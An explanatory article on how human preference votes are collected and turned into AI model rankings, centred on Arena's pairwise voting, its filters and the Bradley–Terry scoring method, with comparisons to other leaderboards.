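# Human preference ratings in AI model evaluation and how they are combined with benchmarks

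## Preference ratings, benchmarks and composites

AI model evaluation means measuring how well AI models perform, usually to compare them. Most published comparisons of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, use two kinds of measurement. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that gives each model a number. A *preference rating* is a person's judgement of how good an AI answer is, given either as a choice between answers or as a grade. Some publishers also combine several evaluation scores into a single number, called a *composite*.

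GSM8K is a typical benchmark. Its test set has 1,319 school mathematics word problems, each with one correct number as its answer. A program checks only the model's final number against the correct one, so the score doesn't depend on whether people like the model's working. A model that gets 1,200 problems right scores 91%.

A preference rating records a reader's judgment of a model's answer. Suppose someone asks two models for a note turning down a wedding invitation, reads both notes and picks the second. That is a *pairwise vote*, one person's choice between two answers to the same prompt (the text the user typed in). A grade of 4 out of 5 for the second note would also be a preference rating. A single vote carries almost no information about the models, so evaluators pool many votes. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported that GPT-4 Turbo had a win rate of 68% against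 an older version of GPT-4, over 2,564 votes.

A composite's ranking of models can depend on how it weights its components. Suppose model A scores 90% on a benchmark and wins 45% of its votes against a common set of rivals, while model B scores 80% and wins 60%. A plain average ranks B first, by 70 to 67.5. Giving the benchmark three quarters of the weight ranks A first, by 78.75 to 75. Both averages also treat a percentage point of accuracy and a percentage point of win rate as the same kind of quantity, though there is no obvious reason to.

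### How one vote works

The best-known source of preference ratings is Arena, a free public website where anyone can put a prompt to two unnamed models and vote on their answers. Visitors write their own prompts, such as a request for a poem, a piece of broken code or a question about tax. The site picks the two models and shows their answers side by side.

The visitor reads both answers and chooses. Arena's *How It Works* gives voters one criterion, which answer best fits their needs. Voters get no checklist and no instruction to verify facts. A visitor who cannot decide can send a follow-up prompt, and the same two models answer again. Chiang and colleagues also describe "tie" and "both are bad" buttons for people who remain unsure. A vote for one of the two answers is called a *decisive vote*.

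After a visitor votes, the site reveals which models wrote the answers. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, updated in November 2026, the site then draws new models for the next prompt, even in the same chat.

A voter who knows that one answer comes from a famous company may well favour it, so Arena's *FAQ* limits the rankings to votes cast before the models' names appear. Votes in the site's Side by Side mode, where visitors choose the models themselves, do not count. Its Direct mode is an ordinary chat with one model and has no voting. Some of the models in the blind comparisons are unreleased. They appear under codenames and enter the public ranking only if the company releases them.

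The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method, converts the votes into one score per AI model. Arena's listing policy of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model gets a public score.

Chiang and colleagues explain that visitors choose between answers instead of grading them because it is hard to hold a large crowd to one grading standard. One visitor might give an answer a 4 and another a 3, but both can say which answer they prefer. However, a vote does not record how much better the winner was, so a narrow preference counts the same as an overwhelming one.

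### Who runs Arena

Arena began as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley. LMSYS, a research collective that had just built an open chatbot called Vicuna, opened the site as Chatbot Arena in late April 2023. A week later, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) published the first ranking in *Chatbot Arena*. It used about 4,700 votes to rank nine openly available models, and Vicuna came first.

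The name has changed twice since. In September 2024 the project moved to its own site, lmarena.ai. LMSYS presented the move as a way to give it more independence (*Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). In April 2025 the researchers formed a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., which soon relaunched the site as LMArena with $100 million of seed funding. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, lists the company's co-founders as Anastasios Angelopoulos, Wei-Lin Chiang and Ion Stoica. On 28 January 2026 the company renamed the site Arena, on the grounds that it had outgrown the "LM", which stood for language models. Arena now also ranks models that make images and video, build websites, search the web and carry out long tasks as agents.

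The site had about 240,000 votes by January 2024. Angelopoulos reported in *$100M in eight months* that by mid-2026 it had more than 82 million votes and more than 700 million conversations. That is roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations, partly because some modes have no voting.

Arena is also a business. Constantin put its annualised revenue at 100 million dollars in June 2026, and a funding round in October valued it at 3.1 billion dollars, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). It sells evaluations to companies, developers and AI laboratories, including some whose models it ranks. Credit-rating agencies have a similar arrangement. This does not show that the rankings are skewed, but it makes outside checking more valuable. Arena publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its votes, so outsiders can test the method but cannot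 recompute the whole current leaderboard.

### Where the method comes from

Long before chatbots, psychologists used comparisons to measure things for which no instrument exists, such as how serious a crime seems or how heavy a weight feels. Louis Thurstone set out the theory in 1927 in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He assumed that each item provokes a reaction that varies somewhat from one occasion to the next, and that a person comparing two items picks whichever provokes the stronger reaction at that moment. If two items provoke equally strong reactions on average, each wins half the time. The further apart their averages are, relative to the variation, the more often the item with the higher average wins, so the distance between the averages can be calculated from the share of wins. In the simplest version of the theory, an item that wins 84% of the time has an average about one unit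 higher, where the unit is the standard deviation of the difference between the two reactions.

The basic form of the law applied to one observer who compared many items and could not call any two of them equal. Arena pools votes from millions of people and allows ties, so later statisticians had to extend the law considerably to cover this kind of data.

In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone called his unit of measurement "frankly subjective" but pointed out that it still allows formal checks of internal consistency. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the scale predicts how often A should beat C, and anyone can check that prediction. Zheng and colleagues ran this kind of check on their first 4,700 votes and found that the win rates predicted by their scores matched the observed win rates relatively well. This is decent evidence that voters' preferences fit on one scale, but it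 doesn't show what the scale measures, since a crowd that consistently preferred long answers would pass the same test.

Telephone engineers already had instruments for measuring signals, but they adopted graded ratings to learn whether a call sounded acceptable to the person on the line. A laboratory plays recorded speech to listeners, who rate each sample from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and the average is called the mean opinion score. The International Telecommunication Union standardized the procedure in Recommendation P.800 in 1996.

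Machine translation researchers have used both grades and rankings. In the yearly evaluations that grew into the Conference on Machine Translation, judges at first graded each translation on two five-point scales, one for fluency and one for how much of the meaning it preserved. In 2007 the organisers found that judges agreed more when they ranked translations against each other, and ranking soon became the main method. About ten years later the evaluations returned to grades, on a scale from 0 to 100.

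In 2023 LMSYS faced a version of the translators' problem. New chatbots were appearing every week, their answers were open-ended, and Zheng and colleagues saw no easy way to write a program to judge them. They had tried using GPT-4 as the judge for Vicuna, but wanted a method that could keep adding new models. Arena used blind pairwise votes, which were an old solution, but the voters and the questions were new. An earlier collection of preference data from the AI company Anthropic held about 339,000 conversations from 143 people. By January 2024 Arena had about 243,000 from some 90,000 people, all of whom had brought their own questions.

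### What each kind of evidence captures

Chiang and colleagues sort evaluations by whether the questions are fixed or fresh and by whether the score depends on a correct answer or on preference.

| | Fixed questions | Fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Score depends on a correct answer** | MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), HellaSwag (choosing the sensible end of a passage), GSM-8K | Codeforces (weekly programming contests) |
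| **Score depends on preference, human or approximated** | MT-Bench and AlpacaEval (set questions, with an AI model as judge) | Arena |

Most benchmarks sit in the top left corner, partly because evaluations there are cheap to run and anyone can repeat them. Their scores are also easy to interpret. A model that scores 91% on GSM-8K can solve most school maths word problems of that type, and anyone who doubts the result can inspect the questions.

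Chiang and colleagues raise three objections to such benchmarks. The questions are closed, while people use chatbots for open-ended conversation. The questions also stay the same, so they can leak into later models' training data, and a high score may then reflect memorization. Finally, many tasks people care about, such as writing a tactful letter, have no correct answer to check against.

The table helps show that only part of this is an argument for preference ratings. Leakage is a problem with fixed questions, and a benchmark that uses new questions with correct answers, such as a weekly programming contest, largely avoids it without asking for anyone's opinion. The case for preference ratings is strongest on the other two points. If the task is to write a tactful letter, a reader's reaction is close to what one wants to measure.

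The Next Web's *Who decides the best AI?* (2026) notes that Arena measures whether people prefer an answer, not whether it is correct. Someone who asks about a drug interaction usually doesn't know the answer, so a confident wrong answer can easily beat a correct one that hedges. The article also reports criticisms that voting can favour answers with surface appeal, and that the people who choose to vote may not want the same things as, say, lawyers or nurses. Scale AI, a rival evaluator, has built a ranking called SEAL Showdown that is intended to be more representative across languages, regions and professions.

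Chiang and colleagues compared crowd votes with expert judgements and found good agreement, which would be surprising if voters were mostly responding to polish. But the conversations in their data averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes came after a single exchange. At that point a voter can tell whether an explanation is clear, but is much less likely to find out whether the code still runs next week or whether the legal citation exists.

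When Arena renamed itself, it argued that its users' activity gives signals of real-world usefulness that no fixed benchmark can capture alone. By mid-2026 it was measuring more than votes, including whether agents complete their tasks and how often they make things up. Both questions have right answers, and the company with the largest stake in voting measures them separately, so a high vote score is probably not enough to settle them.

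Developers can tune a model to a well-known benchmark, and Arena shares some of its voters' feedback with developers so that they can improve their models. A model can therefore rise in a benchmark or Arena ranking because it has become more useful or because its developers have learned what scores well there.

### The decision behind a single ranking

A software company that wants a coding assistant and a charity that wants help with letters to donors may both check the top entry on the same leaderboard. The leaderboard's makers had to decide whether to count human preference votes in the ranking.

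Evaluators can avoid deciding how to combine the results by printing them in separate columns. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 8)* did this in June 2023, listing a score based on 42,000 votes, an MT-Bench score with GPT-4 as the judge, and an MMLU score. But a buyer who needs one model still has to combine the scores somehow, even if only by glancing at the columns and giving one more weight.

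Anyone who publishes or relies on a single ranking therefore has to decide whether preference ratings should count towards it. If they should, that person also has to decide whose votes to use and on which kinds of prompt, what to correct for, how to put a vote score on the same scale as a percentage of correct answers, and how much the vote score can change a model's rank.

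## Collecting the ratings

### Votes or grades

Arena asks people to vote for the better response rather than grade each one, because a large crowd won't grade by the same standard. Researchers who have tried both formats mostly find that raters are more consistent when they compare responses, but the gain is often modest.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, shows that raters use the same grading scale differently. On a scale from 1 to 5, the harshest rater gave an average of 2.30 and the most generous 3.65. One rater gave a 1 or a 5 to 10% of items, and another did so for 81%. An item's average grade therefore depends partly on who graded it. Raters who compared items in pairs agreed more closely with the consensus. The rank correlation between one rater's ordering and the consensus, where 1 means an identical order, ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for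 pairwise raters and from 0.71 to 0.87 for graders.

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators judge the same translations in three ways. In the first, a translator marked the errors in a single translation by type and severity, which produced a score. In the second, the translator marked errors in two translations side by side. In the third, the translator saw both translations and said only which was better and by how much. The table shows how much the translators agreed with each other, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

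| | One at a time, errors marked | Side by side, errors marked | Side by side, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Asking translators only which of two translations was better did only slightly better than having them score one translation at a time. The one large gain came from having them mark errors while comparing the two side by side. Translators who saw one translation at a time often flagged an error in it but missed the same error in another. For Chinese to English, their marks on shared errors matched 27% of the time, compared with 68% when they saw both translations together. Agreement was low with every method, partly because Song and colleagues had deliberately paired systems of similar quality. All three methods still ranked the systems stably. Probably the best argument for collecting only preferences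 is that they rank systems about as well and cost about a third less than one-at-a-time scoring.

Asking raters to compare replies can also make the ratings less reliable. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) concluded from a pilot study that people judge a chatbot's reply as either reasonable or not, so asking which of two reasonable replies is more reasonable mostly produces noise. It asked for a yes or no on each reply instead.

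A vote also doesn't show whether either answer was good. For *Command A* (2025), its report on the model of the same name, the AI company Cohere collected both ratings and votes. Annotators graded each of two answers from 1 to 5, could tag common faults, and then compared the two, choosing "much better", "slightly better" or a tie. Cohere found that the finer scale gave annotators more confidence in their choices, but that accounting for the strength of preference did not change its ranking of models, which is some reassurance about Arena's simpler votes.

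*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 grades for each of 750 answers to open-ended prompts, along with separate pairwise judgements. Having 25 grades makes it possible to distinguish an answer that everybody finds mediocre from one that half the raters love and half dislike. Arena can't make that distinction because it gets only one vote on each pair of answers. Grades are the better choice when the level of quality matters, as long as someone checks that the graders' standards aren't drifting.

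### Whose prompts

Chiang and colleagues expected that letting Arena's visitors ask their own questions would encourage them to come and would capture a wide range of real uses. The mix of prompts therefore depends on who visits. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 by topic and found that about 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software. More than 1,000 were just greetings, and another 205 asked how many r's there are in "strawberry", a question people like to test chatbots with.

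Two other public rankings also let people choose their own topics, but the mix was different. HUMAINE is run by Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) classified 71.5% of its conversations as information seeking and only 2.4% as technical assistance. The most common subject was health. On SEAL Showdown, coding made up 12.4% of prompts, according to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). The three sets of categories don't match exactly, but the differences are probably too large for labelling to explain. Being unusually good at code helps a model's ranking more on Arena than on HUMAINE.

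Evaluators can instead use a fixed set of prompts. Cohere used 800 and measured each model's win rate against the same competitor. No model can then benefit from getting easier prompts, and the company can repeat the test on its next model. Arena achieves much of the same fairness by choosing models at random, since over thousands of votes each model should face about the same mix of prompts. This only works for models that were on the site at the same time, and Arena can't repeat past votes with a new model.

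Someone has to choose the prompts in a fixed set, and those prompts can leak. Scale AI kept the prompts for its earlier SEAL leaderboards private to prevent leaks, but this also keeps outsiders from inspecting them.

Arena has tried something in between by filtering users' prompts after collecting them. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a separate "Expert" ranking, introduced in November 2025, that uses only the 5.5% of prompts that are most specific and need the deepest reasoning.

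### Who does the rating

An open website gets large numbers of votes at almost no cost per vote, but has little control over who casts them. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) sorts the resulting bad votes into three kinds. Apathetic votes come from people who click at random, adversarial votes from people trying to push a particular model up, and arbitrary votes from personal taste on questions with no right answer. Filters can reduce the first two, but personal taste is harder to call an error because it is part of what a preference rating measures. An open site's ratings may reflect the taste of only one section of the public, yet be presented as everyone's.

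HUMAINE is the most thorough attempt so far to collect ratings that represent the wider population. Petrova and colleagues paid 23,404 people in the United States and Britain £9 an hour to compare 28 models. They recruited separately for 22 groups, each defined by country and by age band, ethnicity or political affiliation, such as Americans aged 55 and over or British Liberal Democrats. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. Participants picked a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, with a median of six. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how far each group's preferences differed from the average, and weighted the groups to match census figures.

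Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Raters differed most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. For example, Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second and tenth among the same age groups.

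The figure of 2.8 places needs some care because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight difference in taste, or chance, can move one of them several places. But chance should affect the rankings by ethnicity and politics to a similar degree, so the finding that age matters most is more reliable than the figure itself. Prolific's *HUMAINE* (2025), which describes an earlier round with 27 models, reported that the differences between groups were not large enough to change the top of the ranking fundamentally.

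A paid panel weighted to census data is still not a random sample of the public, because everyone on it had signed up to do online studies. The researchers also did not stratify by education or income, and the study covers only two countries. Prolific sells access to panels like this one, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that open voting is unrepresentative.

Scale AI's SEAL Showdown draws its raters from the existing contributors to the company's data-labelling platform. Scale AI presents them as more representative than the hobbyists on other sites, with people from over 100 countries and 200 professional domains. They aren't paid to vote, but a Scale product manager told Bloomberg that they see free access to leading models as the perk (*Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, 2025). Scale verifies its users and allows each of them one account,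 which makes the vote harder to rig.

Scale AI's figures only partly support the word "representative". Users are spread across regions, with 32% in Asia, 25% in North America and 20% in Europe. But their median age is 31, 88.6% have been to college, and only 7.4% are 55 or older. If HUMAINE is right about age, Showdown has too few of the people whose preferences differ most from those of the young. However, Scale publishes these figures and can rank models separately by age, profession or region, which is hard to do on a site with anonymous visitors.

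Domain experts are the third option. Scale recruited vetted specialists for its earlier SEAL leaderboards. The case for experts is strongest when an ordinary reader can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, as with a question about a drug interaction. But experts still disagree with each other. The translators in Song and colleagues' study did this kind of work regularly, and their agreement never exceeded 0.36.

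Cost limits how many ratings both panels and experts can provide. A HUMAINE comparison took about 15 minutes, or £2.25 at Prolific's rate. Collecting 2,400 decisive votes on one pair of models would cost about £6,000 in participant payments, and there are 378 possible pairs among 28 models.

### One verdict or several

HUMAINE asks participants five questions about each conversation, compared with Arena's one. Participants picked a winner or declared a tie on task performance and reasoning, communication style, how smoothly the model adapted, and trust and safety, and then did the same for the models overall. Prolific had chosen the four specific criteria after a pilot study, using factor analysis, which identifies ratings that tend to rise and fall together.

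The extra questions reveal differences between models that a single overall rating would hide. xAI's Grok 3 ranked second on task performance but eighth on communication style. Magistral Medium ranked second on adapting smoothly, seventh on task performance and twelfth on trust and safety. Someone choosing a model for legal research would use different rankings from someone choosing one for conversation practice.

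Some criteria barely distinguished between models. Participants declared a tie on trust and safety in 65% of comparisons, but on the overall winner in only 10%. Petrova and colleagues suggest either that the models had become equally safe or that ordinary conversation gives people little to judge safety by. The second explanation seems likely to account for many of the ties, since a chat about football, for example, rarely tests a model's ethics. Participants' safety ratings don't mean much if their conversation never touched on safety.

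The tie rates also suggest what people reward when they pick an overall winner. The youngest group called a tie on task performance in 32% of comparisons and the oldest in 39%, but overall ties were much rarer, at 9.7% and 12.5%. So in at least a fifth of comparisons, people picked an overall winner despite seeing no difference in how well the two models did the task. They may have been responding to style, where only 17% to 20% of comparisons were ties. An overall rating alone would not show this, so it is worth asking more than one question when the budget allows.

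### Ties

A rater who can't decide but has to choose will pick more or less at random. Cohere's formula counts a tie as half a win for each model, which gives the same result on average as a random pick, but with less noise. This reduction in noise is the main argument for allowing ties. Of the Arena votes that Jung and colleagues analysed, 27.5% were ties or "both are bad".

The argument against a tie button is that people use it differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, one pairwise rater never declared a tie and another declared one 25.7% of the time, and raters who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. Some of those ties probably hid real differences in quality. A tie button also doesn't stop people from choosing arbitrarily. Arena visitors who had typed only a greeting still picked a winner in 79% of cases, though the two replies were often nearly the same.

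Showdown splits the tie option into "both good" and "both bad", and Arena has a "both are bad" button. These options recover a little of the information about absolute quality that votes otherwise lose. A score based only on which model won doesn't use this information, but it would be useful to a developer who wants to know where every model fails.

### Which models meet

If votes were divided equally among all pairs of models, many would go to contests with an obvious result. Chiang and colleagues therefore concentrated votes on pairs of similar strength, where the outcome was most uncertain. HUMAINE did much the same within each of its 22 groups.

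Scale AI publishes a formula for this, which it adapted from earlier work. The probability of choosing a pair $a$ is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\Sigma_a}{N_a}} - \sqrt{\frac{\Sigma_a}{N_a+1}}$$

where $N_a$ is the number of comparisons of that pair so far and $\Sigma_a$ is the estimated variance of their results. The first term is the current standard error of the pair's win rate, and the second is what the standard error would be after one more vote. The difference is how much one more vote would help. For two evenly matched pairs, one with 100 votes and the other with 1,000, the formula makes the first about 31 times as likely to come up. It also favours close contests, because variance is highest when each side wins half the time.

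Scale can't follow the formula exactly, because Showdown interrupts a conversation to offer a comparison, and one of the two answers always comes from the model the user was already talking to. Instead, Scale uses the formula to draw a pool of pairs, then waits for a user who is chatting with one of the models in the pool.

Arena has since moved closer to giving models equal chances of appearing. Its listing policy gives public models roughly the same chance, with higher chances for new and leading ones, and at least one model in every battle must be public. This leaves the company some discretion over how often each developer's models appear. To keep differences in frequency from distorting the scores, Arena gives less weight to votes on common matchups, which widens the margins of error.

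### Arena's filters

Arena does not count every vote it receives. In July 2025 it strengthened two filters, and its changelog describes their effects. One filter limits how many votes count for each of the most frequent 0.5% of prompts, which removes around 10% of all votes. Without it, a question that spread on social media could noticeably affect the ranking. The filter finds repeats by hashing, which normally matches only identical text, so reworded copies of a popular question may get through.

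The other filter protects the blind test, since a visitor can ask a model its name and then vote for a favourite company. Arena originally searched conversations for the names of models and companies. It now also uses a language model to find prompts that try to expose a model's identity, and it drops those conversations, which account for under 4% of votes. The filter can't catch visitors who recognise a model by its style.

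Since 17 September 2025, Arena has also removed votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns, because it considers their choices arbitrary. The changelog entry doesn't include the test used or the share of votes removed, so it is hard to judge how well the filter works. It would probably miss someone who votes carefully on most prompts but carelessly on greetings.

In January 2026 Arena rebuilt its data pipeline to apply the filters more consistently, and the rankings changed only slightly. This is mildly encouraging because it means the order of the models did not depend much on votes the filters had missed. HUMAINE had less to remove. An AI model monitored its conversations for low-effort messages and warned the participants who sent them. Participants were removed after three warnings, and fewer than 1.6% reached that limit.

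### Battles inside ordinary chats

Most people use chatbots without intending to evaluate them. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of the one-model chats in its Direct mode into battles between two randomly drawn models. After voting, the user returns to the ordinary chat. Arena began counting these votes in its rankings on 12 May 2026 and said it would gradually add those from the previous two months.

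The change altered what the rankings measure. According to the changelog, in-chat battles follow an earlier conversation and tend to involve longer and harder prompts, coding and instruction following. In several ways this is an improvement, since someone halfway through fixing a program knows what a good answer has to do, while a visitor who types in a riddle may not care. But a model that is strong at coding could have gained points that spring without changing at all. Arena told readers to expect slight shifts in scores.

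These battles also produce no ties, because Arena discards those where the user skips the vote. If people skip mostly when the answers look equally good, the data leaves out the closest contests. Showdown avoids this problem by letting users decline only before either answer appears. Arena also found two new biases in the in-chat votes, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the company whose model answered the earlier turns, and it adjusts the scores for both.

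### How many votes are enough

Suppose two models are about equally good and an evaluator wants to know their true win rate to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The margin of error for a win rate $p$ after $n$ decisive votes is $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Setting $p$ to 0.5 and the margin to 0.02 gives

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.25}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}401$$

If 27.5% of votes are ties, as in the 2025 Arena data, the evaluator needs to collect about 3,300 votes to get about 2,400 decisive ones.

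Arena reports its scores on a scale like that of chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A 52% win rate corresponds to a lead of $400 \log_{10}(0.52/0.48)$, or about 14 points. The same formula gives the other rows of the table.

| Win rate | Lead in Arena points | Decisive votes for a margin that small |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 35 | 384 |
| 52% | 14 | 2,401 |
| 51% | 7 | 9,604 |
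| 50.5% | 3.5 | 38,416 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many votes. An evaluator who wants to show that one model is better may need more votes than the margin of error suggests. With 2,401 votes and a true win rate of 52%, the result has only an even chance of being clearly above 50%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 4,900 votes.

On Arena's text leaderboard of 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, 7 more than the second-place model. By the formula, it should win about 51% of decisive votes between the two. The fifteenth-place model was 34 points behind Gemini, which should beat it only about 55% of the time. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes to list a model. With that few votes, a score has a margin of error of roughly 22 points either way, even if every vote is decisive and every opponent is evenly matched, so a new model could easily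 belong ten places higher or lower.

The calculation also assumes that votes are independent draws from the population of interest. Extra votes reduce chance error, but even nine million won't correct the bias that arises if voters are younger than that population or ask more programming questions.

Arena had 9,241,799 votes on 427 text models. Those models form 90,951 possible pairs, so there were about 100 votes per pair on average, though many pairs have presumably never been compared because Arena retires old models. A hundred votes are enough to estimate a win rate only to within about 10 percentage points. A usable ranking of all 427 models therefore has to draw on indirect evidence, such as how two models each did against the same opponents.

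## Turning pairwise votes into scores

Using indirect evidence requires a rule for combining it. If voters prefer model A to model B 60% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, A is presumably better than C, but the two results don't by themselves give a win rate for A against C. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model to estimate one. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929 as a way to score tournaments, and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formalised it in 1952.

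### From odds to scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a positive number, its strength. The odds between two competitors equal the ratio of their strengths. A competitor of strength 3 should win three votes against a competitor of strength 2 for every two it loses, which is a win rate of 60%. With $\gamma_A$ for the strength of A,

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\gamma_A}{\gamma_A + \gamma_B}$$

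Odds therefore multiply. In the example, A beats B at odds of 1.5 to 1, and B beats C at the same odds. A should then beat C at 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, which is 2.25/3.25, or 69%, and this prediction requires no votes between A and C. The Bradley–Terry model predicts the win rates of all 90,951 pairs of Arena text models from 426 free parameters.

Analysts usually work with the logarithm of the strength, $s = \ln \gamma$, because scores then subtract where strengths divide:

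$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Thurstone's theory uses a bell curve instead of the Bradley–Terry model's logistic curve and gives nearly the same result. A's win rate over C is 69.4% instead of 69.2%.

The formula uses only the difference $s_A - s_B$, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change any prediction. The votes therefore don't determine where zero lies, and whoever fits the scores has to choose. Some analysts make the scores sum to zero. Arena instead fixed the score of one model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025). A score of 1,500 means nothing on its own and isn't comparable with a 1,500 on another leaderboard.

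To get its chess-like scale, Arena multiplies each $s$ by 400/ln 10, or about 173.7, and adds a constant. For Arena scores $R_A$ and $R_B$, the formula becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

A 100-point lead gives an expected win rate of $1/(1 + 10^{-0.25})$, or 64%. In the example, A leads B by 70 points, B leads C by 70, and A leads C by 141. Win rates don't add up the way these leads do. The first 100 points of a lead raise the win rate from 50% to 64%, while the fourth 100 raise it only from 85% to 91%.

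### Fitting all the votes at once

Real votes never follow the formula exactly, so the scores have to be a compromise. Any set of scores gives each vote a probability. Multiplying these together gives the probability of the whole record of votes, which statisticians call the likelihood:

$$L(s) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t^{\,y_t} (1 - p_t)^{1 - y_t}, \qquad p_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_{i_t} - s_{j_t})}}$$

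Vote $t$ is between models $i_t$ and $j_t$, and $y_t$ is 1 if the first model won and 0 if the second did. A computer searches for the scores that maximize $L$. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a voting platform for questions about scientific literature, treats the problem as logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Each vote becomes a row of data with 1 for the first model, −1 for the second and 0 for all the others.

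The best-fitting scores make each model's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Suppose each pair among A, B and C gets 100 votes. A beats B 60–40 and B beats C 60–40. From those two results, the formula would predict that A beats C 69–31, but A wins that pair 60–40 too. The best-fitting scores give A a 57% chance against B, B a 57% chance against C, and A a 63% chance against C. Each prediction is off by about three percentage points, but A's predicted wins, 57 and 63, still add up to its actual total of 120.

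If the models fall into two groups that are never compared with each other, the votes can't rank one group's models against the other's. A model that has won every vote has no finite best score, because a higher score always fits the votes better.

LMArena publishes its ranking code as a free package called Arena-Rank. The package also accepts extra terms in the log-odds, which Arena uses to adjust for answer length and formatting. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, by Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, extends the method to competitors made of several parts, each contributing to the competitor's strength.

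### Why Arena gave up Elo updating

At first Arena borrowed its method from chess as well as its scale. Under the system that Arpad Elo devised for chess players, ratings change after every game. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, write the update as

$$R_A^{\text{new}} = R_A + K\,(y - E_A)$$

where $y$ is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a draw, $E_A$ is the win rate that the current ratings predict, and $K$ sets the size of the step. B's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction.

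Elo ratings depend on the order of the games. Suppose A and B both start at 1,000, $K$ is 32, and each wins one game. If A wins first, A rises to 1,016 and B falls to 984. A is now the favourite, so it loses more than 16 points when B wins the second game, and A finishes at 998.5 with B at 1,001.5. If B wins first, the final ratings are reversed, so the more recent winner is ahead in both cases. Fitting all the games together gives the two models equal scores in either order.

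*Chatbot Arena: New models & Elo system update* (Chiang, Li et al., 2023) reports that the Arena team noticed considerable variation in its Elo ratings when the site launched. The team tried adjusting $K$, then began shuffling the votes into 1,000 random orders and computing ratings for each. This made the scores stable, but the margins of error were too wide because they reflected the instability of Elo updating. In December 2023 the team switched to a joint Bradley–Terry fit. The average ratings were very similar and the ranking was almost the same, so the main gain was a better estimate of each score's uncertainty.

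Elo updating suits chess because players improve and decline, and because players around the world can compute their ratings without a central record. These reasons mostly don't apply to Arena, which has every vote in one place and rates AI models, most of which don't change after release. However, companies can change the models they run on their own servers without announcing it. Arena had pooled the votes for two versions of GPT-4. When the team separated them, the March 2023 version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152, which is equivalent to a 57% win rate for the March version. Voters may really have preferred the March version, but the team also suggested that the mix of users had shifted, or that the comparison was unfair because the March version had never been compared with the models added after July. The team put the March version back on the site, and after 1,000 new votes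 it was still doing well.

### What a tie is worth

The Bradley–Terry formula does not account for ties, so Arena counts each one as half a win and half a loss. Evaluators do this in slightly different ways that produce the same scores. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* enters a tie as one win and one loss and gives decisive votes double weight. *SciArena* duplicates every vote and counts one copy of each tie as a win for each side.

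Counting a tie as half a win for each model brings their scores closer together. If model A wins 420 of 1,000 votes against model B, loses 280 and ties 300, it has won 60% of the decisive votes, which gives it a lead of 70 points. Splitting the ties lowers A's share to 57% and its lead to 49 points. When ties are split this way and make up 30% of votes, a model with a 100-point lead has a 64% share but wins 70% of the decisive votes.

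Tang and colleagues doubt that a tie means two models are about equally good, which is the assumption behind counting ties this way. They went through about 160,000 votes from three Arena datasets in order, predicting each outcome from the current ratings and then updating them. Skipping the update after ties improved the predictions by a relative 0.5% to 3%, depending on the rating system, while skipping it after the same number of randomly chosen votes made no difference. They also had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 prompts for difficulty and objectivity, and found that ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on those with the most objective answers. For example, two very unequal models will probably tie if someone asks for the capital of France.

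The finding about prompts is plausible and useful. The improvement in prediction applies less directly to Arena, because Tang and colleagues tested systems that update after each vote, and the largest gain was for Elo, which Arena no longer uses. Their version of Bradley–Terry gained 1.1%.

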